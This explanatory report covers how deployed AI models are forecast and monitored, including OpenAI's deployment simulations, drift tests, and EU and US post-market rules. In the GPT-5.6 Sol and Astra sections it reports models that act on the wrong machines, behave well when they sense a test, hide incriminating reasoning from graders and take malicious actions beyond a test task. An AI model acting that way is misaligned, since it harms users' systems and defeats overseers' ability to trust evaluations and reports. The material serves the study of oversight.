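Researchers outside OpenAI cannot replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They used 100,000 of these to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. Using the public conversations, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

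Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the increase could be due to chance. An outside auditor could therefore detect a large difference between two models but would often miss a small one. WildChat may also work less well for other companies' models because all its conversations come from ChatGPT.

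### Uses that do not exist yet

Old conversations contain only what people asked of older models. If a new model can run a company's accounts or work alone for days, people will give it jobs that are not in the sample, and reweighting the sample cannot add them. Williams and colleagues accept this limit and warn against assuming that the method will work after a sudden change in what models can do.

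The simulation also generates only one response per conversation. In preliminary experiments, generating more did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those experiments concerned existing uses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access.

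### Rare harms

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. By the rule of three, a developer would need to simulate about 30 million conversations to be 95% sure of seeing it. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, that failure would happen about 50 times a week.

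The developer could find such failures more easily by deliberately choosing more risky conversations and then correcting for the over-sampling, as Williams and colleagues suggest for future work. They still recommend separate tests in which experts try to provoke severe harm.

### What the graders miss

The 20 tracked categories do not include sycophancy. The closest are emotional reliance and a mental-health category for responses that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and neither would cover a model that praises a bad business plan. Deployment simulation might still have helped in April 2025. The updated GPT-4o would have flattered people in many of the replayed conversations, so a modest sample would have shown it. But OpenAI would have needed a grader for sycophancy, or an audit that treated flattery as a fault, and would have had to decide how much flattery was too much.

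The audit in step 3 is meant to find problems nobody has defined. Williams and colleagues report that it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which the behaviour first appeared. This result is encouraging, but calculator hacking is a single, fairly common kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they tested the audit.

The check after release can also miss the grader's errors, because the same grader labels the simulated and the real responses. If the grader misses half of all deceptive answers, it will miss about half in each set, and the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates are about half their true values. To find the missed cases, people would have to regrade a random sample, as eye doctors did for the Indian screening programme.

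### How OpenAI used the forecasts in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 along with its other safety tests. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method experimental and warns that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with what happened. Forecasts are most useful as evidence when somebody can check them later, so the change made these ones less useful.

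For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both would largely cancel out. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses and that disallowed mental-health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It judged that the increase in sexual content did not materially change the model's risk. The statistical test was lenient enough that about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed by chance.

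OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.6 Sol's work as a coding agent for its own staff. A coding agent runs commands and edits files, and an unreleased model could damage live systems if it repeated old tasks on them, so a second language model imitated the responses of the files, programs and websites involved. The simulation predicted that serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, would be more common than with GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real use inside the company showed an increase of similar size. In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines, but it could not find them and ran a destructive clean-up on three others. OpenAI released the model anyway because such behaviour remained rare, and advised users to supervise long coding tasks.

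In September, the forecast for GPT-6 Astra was more favourable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. If the flags are independent, the true reduction is probably between 30% and 70%. OpenAI cited this result in its *Safety overview* (2026) as part of its public case that Astra was better aligned.

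Evaluation awareness makes that result harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. The newsletter Transformer raised the concern that Astra might be behaving well in order to pass. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is good evidence that awareness does not explain the whole result, although the model may have been aware in other tasks without putting it into words.

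The graders may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, because they relied largely on the model's written reasoning and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. This could explain some of the drop from 73 flags to 34. OpenAI could estimate how much by having people compare what each model did in a sample of unflagged tasks, without relying on the reasoning.

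Tests of unusual situations were less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model took malicious actions outside the challenge, such as trying to get harmful code accepted into an open-source project. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how far this affected its actions. A model may behave worse in a test it treats as simulated than it would in use, so evaluation awareness can make test results too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

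## Experiments on detecting failure after release

OpenAI could check its forecasts because it kept labelling real responses after each release. Most deployers have less information. They can monitor a model's inputs and outputs, the correct answers when these become available, and complaints.

A model's inputs and outputs are available immediately, but checking whether the outputs are right requires the correct answers, which often come late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender, which may learn of a default only months after making the loan. Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but people report only the mistakes they notice, so Aravind's monitoring in India relied on regrading a random sample.

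### Comparing recent data with a reference sample

A drift test checks whether recent cases could plausibly come from the same distribution as a reference sample, usually from a period when the model worked well. It needs no correct answers. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, applied one to chest X-rays as follows:

1. Convert each image into a short list of numbers that summarises it.
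2. Take 200 reference images and 200 recent ones, and calculate the distance between the two groups' averages, D = ‖average of φ(reference) − average of φ(recent)‖². The function φ expands each list so that differences in spread, and not only in the average, also affect D.
3. Mix the 400 images, split them at random into two groups of 200, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this 999 times.
4. Count the random splits whose distance is at least as large as the real one. If there are b of them, p = (1 + b) / 1,000. Raise an alarm if p is below 0.05.

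If nothing has changed, the real split is equivalent to another random split, so its distance should be typical of theirs. If only four of the 999 random splits have a distance at least as large, p is 0.005 and the test raises an alarm.

The lists can describe the images or the model's outputs. The choice of reference also matters because a test that compares July with January may detect only a seasonal difference.

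### Chest X-rays when COVID-19 arrived

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) applied such tests to 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. They used a model to look for 14 findings. Each comparison used 500 images from one period and 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between the periods.

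In March 2020, a hazy pattern in both lungs, which had been uncommon, suddenly became common, and fewer people came in with other illnesses. Radiologists could plainly see the change, but the model's AUC, averaged over the findings, stayed about the same. A drift test that used both the images and the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay.

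Monitoring accuracy alone would therefore have missed a large change in the patients. But the model may have remained accurate despite the change, in which case the alarm had no practical consequence for those 14 findings. The experiment cannot show whether it did, because the reference answers were extracted from radiologists' reports by software, and a new disease could have affected that software too.

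Kore and colleagues also created artificial drifts by replacing part of a 4,000-image sample with images of patients from one group. The combined test detected an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected extra patients over 65 only when the increase reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. The test detected a 40% increase in men with 4,000 images in each sample, but no increase at all with 500. COVID-19 must have changed the images a great deal to be detected in samples of 500. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, so the alarm could come too late to be useful.

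### Alarms when no prediction has changed

Badea and colleagues built a case in which an alarm could not mean lost accuracy. The last step of their models multiplies 1,024 internal numbers, h, by a table of weights, W, and adds a constant, c, to give the outputs, Wh + c. Some changes δ to h leave every output the same, because W(h + δ) + c = Wh + c whenever Wδ = 0.

The researchers made three such changes of increasing size to each of two models. A drift test on the models' internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, although no prediction had changed. A test on five of the outputs correctly raised none.

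The researchers then distorted the images in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and changes in brightness. The test on the model's internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and the test on its outputs in 52%. Some of the first test's extra alarms may concern changes that make no difference to the predictions, so its higher alarm rate doesn't necessarily make it the better test.

Some output signals did help predict harm. The researchers measured harm mainly by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the finding is present, 0 if not). The shift in the model's average predicted probabilities forecast the rise in this score with an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for a baseline that assumed the average harm from other distortions. But the same signal was 63% less accurate than the baseline at forecasting the loss of AUC.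 A deployer must therefore decide which kind of failure matters before choosing what to monitor.

The distortions were artificial. Both models also scored below the researchers' minimum AUC of 0.75 on these images, but their weakness is unlikely to explain the result in the test with unchanged outputs, because two better models gave the same result there.

### Different customers or a broken table

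Even when a shift affects accuracy, a drift alarm doesn't identify the cause. Leest and colleagues use the example of a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. One week the recorded listening time falls. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave, or a database fault may have failed to match some users with their listening records and filled in zeros, though those users are no more likely to leave than before. The input data can look the same in both cases, but the first may require retraining the model and the second repairing the database.

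Two existing techniques estimate current accuracy from older cases with known outcomes. Reweighting assumes that the mix of people has changed. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and applies the old outcomes to them, which suits a fault in how data are recorded. Leest and colleagues tested both techniques on simulated changes and compared the estimated F1 score with the true one. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

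| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each technique works well when its assumption holds. When both changes happened together, either one was worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

Their own method, published in October 2026, reproduces both changes on the old data. If the system's logs show that half of the matches are failing, engineers blank out the listening records of a random half of the old users. They then reweight the old users to resemble the current ones, using only data that the fault has not affected, and run the model on the result. To estimate how much a repair would help, they repeat the calculation with only that fault removed.

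When the streaming data had missing values, this method cut the average error in the F1 estimate to 0.068, compared with 0.099 for reweighting and 0.112 for assuming no change. It also gave the best estimates in most of the other comparisons, which included data on taxi journeys and loans, as well as twelve benchmark datasets.

A 12-week demonstration shows why engineers might want the estimate of how much a repair would help. In week 6, user profiles failed to match for a large share of subscribers, but fixing this would have helped little. A fault in the payment codes was doing more damage. The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled from the week before. The true outcomes took 37 days to arrive, so a company relying on the method would have learned of the drop more than a month late.

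The researchers simulated all the faults, and in the main experiments they assumed that engineers had already identified them. When they introduced four faults at once and left some unidentified, the estimates became less accurate. Nobody has yet shown how well the method works on real incidents.

### How many correct answers it takes

Sooner or later somebody has to count errors. Suppose a model's error rate was 5% before release, and the deployer wants to notice if it reaches 7%. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With p₀ as the old rate and p₁ as the new one, the number of labelled cases needed is:

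n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

= [(1.96 × 0.218 + 0.84 × 0.255) / 0.02]² ≈ 1,030

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. The deployer would expect about 52 errors in 1,030 cases at the old rate and 72 at the new one, and would raise an alarm at 66 or more. A hospital that can label 50 cases a week would need about 20 weeks to label that many. Detecting a jump to 10% would take about 185 cases, or less than four weeks.

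This calculation treats the 5% as known exactly. If that figure comes from a test of limited size, the deployer needs more cases, about 2,200 in each of two equal samples. Checking a subgroup that makes up a tenth of patients takes 1,030 cases from that subgroup, which means either labelling about 10,300 patients drawn at random or sampling the subgroup more heavily.

The sample must also match the current patient population. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women every month because that was once the mix of its patients. If the model errs on 8% of men and 20% of women, the monthly check gives an error rate of 9.2%. If the patient mix reversed, the true error rate would rise to 18.8%, but the check would still give 9.2%. A drift test on the inputs would warn the hospital that its sample is out of date.

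### A change that leaves the inputs alone

An input-drift test cannot detect a pure concept shift, because the inputs stay the same. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated such a shift in *Available Guardrails*, using models that sort users' requests by what the person wants. They left the requests unchanged and turned a small share of the models' confident, correct answers into errors. To monitor the models, they obtained correct answers for 5% of the requests and checked for a problem at 40 points during the simulation.

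When the change was 2.5%, monitoring detected it within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If those probes were requests, only about 100 had correct answers attached, and the change would have added two or three errors among those 100. The monitoring also checked for a change 40 times, so each check required stronger evidence to keep false alarms down. A small change is hard to detect in such a small labelled sample, so a deployer who labelled more of the traffic would do better.

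### Models that decline uncertain cases

A deployer can also limit the damage by letting a model decline some cases and pass them to a person, as Google's eye-screening system did with poor photographs. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, calls this selective prediction. The model gives each case a confidence score, s(x), and answers only if the score reaches a threshold, t. What matters is then the error rate among the cases it answers:

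selective error = P(wrong answer | s(x) ≥ t)

Raising the threshold reduces this error only if wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones. Developers often recalibrate a model so that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), which is also a chapter of Rabanser's thesis, shows why this does little to improve selective prediction. Standard recalibration changes the scores but keeps their order, so a model that declines the least certain tenth of its cases will decline the same ones as before.

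Distribution shift also causes errors, because the scores come from a model trained on different data. Priye and colleagues set a target of 90% accuracy on the requests their models answered. When the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30%, accuracy was only 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact new mix of requests raised it to 93.5%, but the models then answered fewer than half of all requests.

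The other kind of shift, in which confident answers became wrong, was harder to repair. At 5%, recalibrating with fresh labels brought the share of correct answers back up to 91.3%, and the models answered about half of the requests. At 10%, no model could meet the target, and all of them declined every request. A hospital using such a system would then have to handle every case by hand.

Priye and colleagues deliberately made confident answers wrong, so their results show the consequences of unreliable confidence, not how often it occurs. The X-ray experiment is better evidence of its frequency. The gap between confidence and actual accuracy widened in 38 of the experiment's 60 combinations of model and distortion, making confidence less reliable, and narrowed in the other 22.

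Proving that a model meets its target in every subgroup takes a lot of data. Priye and colleagues calculated how many answered cases a developer needs for an 80% chance of confirming that the selective error, the error rate on the cases the model answers, is below 10%. If the true error is 5%, one group needs 179 cases, while fifty groups need 450 each. If the true error is 9%, just under the limit, fifty groups need 13,407 cases each, or about 670,000 in total.

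Deployers should also count how often the model declines to make a prediction, separately for each subgroup. An increase may be the first sign of a shift in the data. It may also be deliberate, since Rabanser shows that someone can manipulate a model's confidence to deny people service while its accuracy stays high.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, a model makes predictions on real cases, but nobody acts on the predictions. Mass General Brigham tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model this way. Shadow running shows how many alerts staff would get, whether the hospital's data reach the model correctly, and how accurate the model is on local patients. Because nobody sees the predictions, they cannot influence the outcomes used to judge them.

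Shadow running also reduces the labelling needed to compare a new model with an old one. Suppose both give a yes-or-no answer on the same 10,000 cases and disagree on 400. The deployer can find out which model makes fewer errors by labelling only those 400, because on the other 9,600 the models are either both right or both wrong. Estimating either model's overall error rate still requires labelling a random sample.

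A silent trial can't show what people will do with the predictions. Nurses may ignore the alerts, or trust them too much. A chatbot's answers affect what the user types next, so replaying old messages can't reproduce a whole conversation.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users, then to more if nothing goes wrong. Engineers call the first stage a canary release. Unlike shadow running, it lets the developer see how people respond, but it also exposes some of them to a possible fault.

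The size of the first stage determines which faults it can reveal. If a service has a million uses a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses has a 63% chance of occurring there on the first day. By the rule of three, the developer must wait three days for a 95% chance, and somebody still has to recognise the fault when it happens. If the first stage consists of one city hospital, even a month of good results reveals little about rural patients.

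If the developer chooses those users at random, the first stage is also an A/B test. OpenAI's sycophantic update did well in an A/B test, so the value of a staged release depends on the measurements the developer uses to decide whether to expand it.

Rollback means restoring the previous version, as OpenAI did in April 2025. It works only if the developer has kept the old model and the data connections it relied on. It can also help find the cause. If the error rate returns to normal, the update probably caused the failure. If it stays high, the cause is more likely a change in the users or a fault in the data, which will also affect the old model. The deployer then needs another fallback, such as going back to manual work.

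Rolling back a model does not undo decisions people have already made. A hospital that withdraws a faulty screening model still has to find the patients it wrongly cleared, so it needs to have recorded which version graded each patient.

### When treatment changes the outcome

A model can appear less accurate each time doctors act on its warning and prevent the harm it predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat them and prevent half of those cases, so only 20 patients deteriorate. The positive predictive value calculated from the records is then 20%, although 40 of the warnings were right.

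Retraining on those records could do harm. The new model would learn that patients with these warning signs often stay well, but not that treatment was the reason, so it might stop flagging them.

The error can also go the other way, as when a sepsis alert prompts the orders that make a patient count as a case.

A period of shadow running before launch avoids both problems. After launch, a hospital could hold back the alerts for a random group of patients and compare the outcomes, but doctors may reasonably object once they believe the alerts save lives. Recording who saw each alert and what they did is easier to justify but gives a less certain answer, because doctors choose whom to treat.

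### Privacy, false alarms and missing standards

Monitoring works best with detailed records, but these can expose people. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) warn that the times and details of a person's activity may identify them even without a name. Publishing only broad summaries reduces this risk, but summaries broad enough to protect individuals can also hide the model's failures on a small subgroup.

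A hospital that runs a daily drift test with a 5% false-alarm rate on each of 20 models should expect an average of one false alarm a day, even if nothing changes. After investigating a few dozen false alarms, staff may stop investigating alarms at all. The hospital can set a stricter threshold or wait for several alarms in a row, but both delay detection of real problems.

NIST's report draws on 87 papers and on workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and wider effects on society. Participants complained of a general lack of standards. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and others did not know what to do after detecting an anomaly.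 Better drift tests would not solve that last problem, because somebody has to decide before launch who receives an alarm and who has the authority to switch the model off.

### How many hospitals monitor

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI in 2025, and 70% used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. Fewer hospitals check how well their AI works, according to national survey data from 2023 and 2024 that Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. Among hospitals that used machine learning, the share that had evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 62.6% to 70.7%, and the share that had checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024,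 58.1% of hospitals reported evaluating and monitoring models after putting them into use.

These figures probably overstate how much useful monitoring hospitals do. The hospitals supplied the answers themselves, usually through the chief information officer. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey asked what proportion of a hospital's predictive models had undergone each kind of evaluation with local data. A hospital that reviews its models once a year could therefore give the same answer as one that checks them daily.

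*Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of 2,425 hospitals in which well-resourced health systems evaluated their models significantly more often than rural hospitals and those in deprived areas did. Patients at the rural and deprived-area hospitals may also differ most from the people in the developer's data.

Some hospitals do not know whom to contact if a model fails. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024.

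## Legal duties to monitor a model after release

US hospitals have largely decided for themselves how closely to monitor their AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. It reviews most such devices before sale, then relies mainly on reports of harm and malfunction. The European Union's AI Act will require monitoring of some systems and divide the work between developers and deployers.

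| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Who must collect performance data | The developer, throughout the system's life; deployers must monitor it too | Developers must investigate complaints but have no general duty to measure accuracy in use |
| Who must report harm | The developer; deployers must alert the developer and the authorities | Developers, and hospitals for deaths and serious injuries |
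| How fast | Within 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most disruptive incidents | Developers within 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases; hospitals within 10 working days |
| Who can order a change | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | The FDA |

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The Act's monitoring duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Some systems qualify because of their use. The European Commission explains that an annex to the Act lists particular uses in eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, education and law enforcement. Others qualify because they are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products, but only if the product requires a conformity assessment by an outside body.

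An eye-screening system like Google's would normally be high-risk because it is a medical device, and a police face search because it is biometric identification. The British searches are outside the Act because the UK has left the EU. The developer of a general chatbot has to make sure people are told they are talking to a machine, but the chatbot is not high-risk unless the developer intends it for one of the listed uses.

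### Data that match the place of use

The European Commission publishes the current text of the four most relevant articles: *Article 10* on data, *Article 72* on monitoring by developers, *Article 73* on incident reports and *Article 26* on deployers.

Under Article 10, developers must train and test a system on data that are "sufficiently representative" for its intended purpose. The data must take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, and developers must look for gaps in the data. A developer would struggle to show that it had followed this rule if it tested a scan-reading model only at hospitals with new scanners, then sold it in a region where a fifth of patients go to hospitals with old ones.

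However, the Act does not set a number for "sufficiently", and the developer decides the intended purpose. The developer could state that the model is only for new scanners and leave old ones out of its data. Hospitals must follow the instructions for use, so those with old scanners would have to do without the model. This protects their patients from an untested model, much as a restricted operational design domain protects Waymo's passengers, but nobody has to build a model that works for them.

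Measuring errors by ethnicity requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. A 2026 amendment lets developers and deployers use such data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only if other data would not be enough. The amendment does not require deployers to do this.

### The developer's monitoring plan

Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, according to a written plan and in proportion to the risk. They must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. These requirements include Article 10, so a developer should arguably check whether a hospital's patients have changed so much that the original test data no longer represent them.

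The article is vague about where the data will come from. Deployers "may" provide the data, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform developers "where relevant". Neither article specifies what a hospital must send or how often. Police forces can also withhold sensitive operational data, so the developer of a face-search system might never find out which matches the operators rejected.

### Reporting serious incidents

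Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the developer must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after the developer or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

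The developer must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in any way that could hide the cause. A developer that rolls back a faulty update would therefore be wise to keep a copy of the faulty version. The national authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. For medical devices, only breaches of fundamental rights are reported under Article 73, because the EU's device law has its own system for reporting injuries.

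These deadlines work best for failures that people can see. If an eye-screening model's sensitivity fell from 97% to 80%, it would miss 200 of every 1,000 patients with the disease instead of 30, but each missed case would look the same as those it missed before. The 15-day period does not start until somebody becomes aware of a serious incident, so regular measurement under Article 72 matters more for this kind of failure.

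### What deployers must do

Under Article 26, deployers must assign trained people with enough authority to oversee the system. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative. They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities.

After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the developer first and then the authorities. If it cannot reach the developer, it takes over the developer's reporting duties. In draft guidance from September 2025, the Commission treats a developer as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer, according to the law firm Freshfields.

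Deployers must keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for eye screening, because a missed case may not be discovered for years. By then, a hospital that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the record of what the model did.

Police forces that search for faces in recorded images must document each use and send annual reports to two regulators. These reports cover how the police use the system, so they might not include error rates.

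### New dates and an uncertain start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the main high-risk rules, including Articles 10 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the eight sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The EU attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

The amendment also removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Under the amendment, developers of some systems built on their own general-purpose models will report incidents to the AI Office, which can order changes and impose fines. Most of the Act will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, but the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law by 2 August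 2028.

Sources disagree on when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply. The postponement covers only part of Chapter III, and both articles are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new laws, lists them as applying to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for incident reporting. The bank's reading fits the rest of the Act better, because the amendment also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. The Act also exempts most systems on the market before the later dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

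This exemption could last for years. A developer that launches a diagnostic model before August 2028 can keep selling the same design without taking on the Act's high-risk duties, although device law still applies. The developer may therefore have a reason to delay a major improvement. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

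Medical devices may be exempted from the AI Act's high-risk requirements before these take effect. According to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, the Commission proposed in December 2025 that AI devices remain within the Act but no longer have to meet those requirements. The Commission could add requirements later. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, objects to parallel duties under the AI Act and device law. The campaign group Health Action International opposed a similar change in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), arguing that devices would still be labelled high-risk but have no meaningful high-risk obligations.

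### Clearance, reports and recalls in the United States

Most AI devices enter the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the developer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device can take the De Novo route, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) warns that gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next through a chain of 510(k) comparisons. Lunde could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and only three to studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

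After a device goes on sale, its developer has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. The developer has only five working days if it must act urgently to prevent serious harm. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries. The FDA collects these reports in a public database called MAUDE. As in Europe, reporting depends on someone suspecting that the device contributed to the harm.

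Developers start most recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one if a device is likely to cause serious harm or death. The remedy may be a software update, as with Waymo's cars.

A developer normally needs a new FDA clearance before it makes a significant change to a device. But it can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will retrain and test the model, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again. The agency finalised non-binding guidance on such plans in December 2024.

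The developer of an eye-screening model might plan to add a new camera if the model's sensitivity is at least 95% on 1,000 photographs taken with it. This would make an anticipated failure much quicker to repair. But the plan only permits changes to the model, and the developer still needs a way to find out that the model is failing.

### Sepsis software and the limits of device review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical software from device regulation. To qualify, a program must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must use medical information to support a health professional's decision, and the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation rather than rely mainly on the software. A tool that lists drug interactions and cites the evidence can meet these conditions. It then needs no FDA clearance and is exempt from the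 reporting rules for devices.

Sepsis alarms fit this exemption poorly, because a nurse has little time to work out how dozens of inputs produced a score. In non-binding guidance from 2022, the FDA treated sepsis alarm software as a device. It relaxed parts of that guidance in January 2026, but the condition about independent review is in the law itself. In 2024, the agency authorised Prenosis's diagnostic tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo route. Epic's first sepsis model had spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance.

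FDA device review might have exposed that model's weaknesses earlier, especially if the agency had asked for results from other hospitals or for predictions made before treatment. But the review could also have missed them, since a developer can get 510(k) clearance without a prospective study in patients.

### The FDA's request for comment and what followed

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged that many developers test AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks. It said these methods "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency asked what people measure after release, where their data come from, what prompts a closer check and how they respond when performance falls. It especially wanted to hear about methods already in large-scale clinical use. The FDA stressed that it was not proposing any change in policy.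 The comment period ended on 1 December 2025.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026). RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported in *GenAI* that the paper received more than 500 comments. In October the agency included AI in its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

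By early December the FDA had also hired ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, to develop a surveillance system for AI devices. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that there are more than 1,600 authorised AI devices and that regulators have had no central way to track how they perform in use. None of these steps requires a developer to measure a device's accuracy after release.

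### Recalls and clinical validation

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared the FDA's records of AI devices with its recall database. By November 2024, 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) had been recalled. There were 182 recall events, about 43% of them within a year of the device's authorisation. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

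A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the numbers, but other researchers have found a similar pattern. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren and Caiani (2026) linked missing information about clinical studies to a higher chance of recall among 903 devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, and that only 13 of those 43 had a reported clinical study. Ren and Caiani cite a finding that about half of all AI devices have such a study. If that holds for these 903, companies recalled about 3% of the devices with a study and nearly 7% of those without one.

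This does not prove that a clinical study prevents recalls, because companies that run studies may also be more careful in other ways. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a fault, so a device with no recalls may work well or may not be getting checked. Most recalls in Lee and colleagues' study involved publicly traded companies, whose products may have more users to find faults.

Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, suggested that regulators require human studies before clearance or "give approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work" (Optometry Times, 2025). Expiring approvals would give developers a strong reason to measure performance in use, but developers would need hospitals' data to do it.

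### Who should monitor

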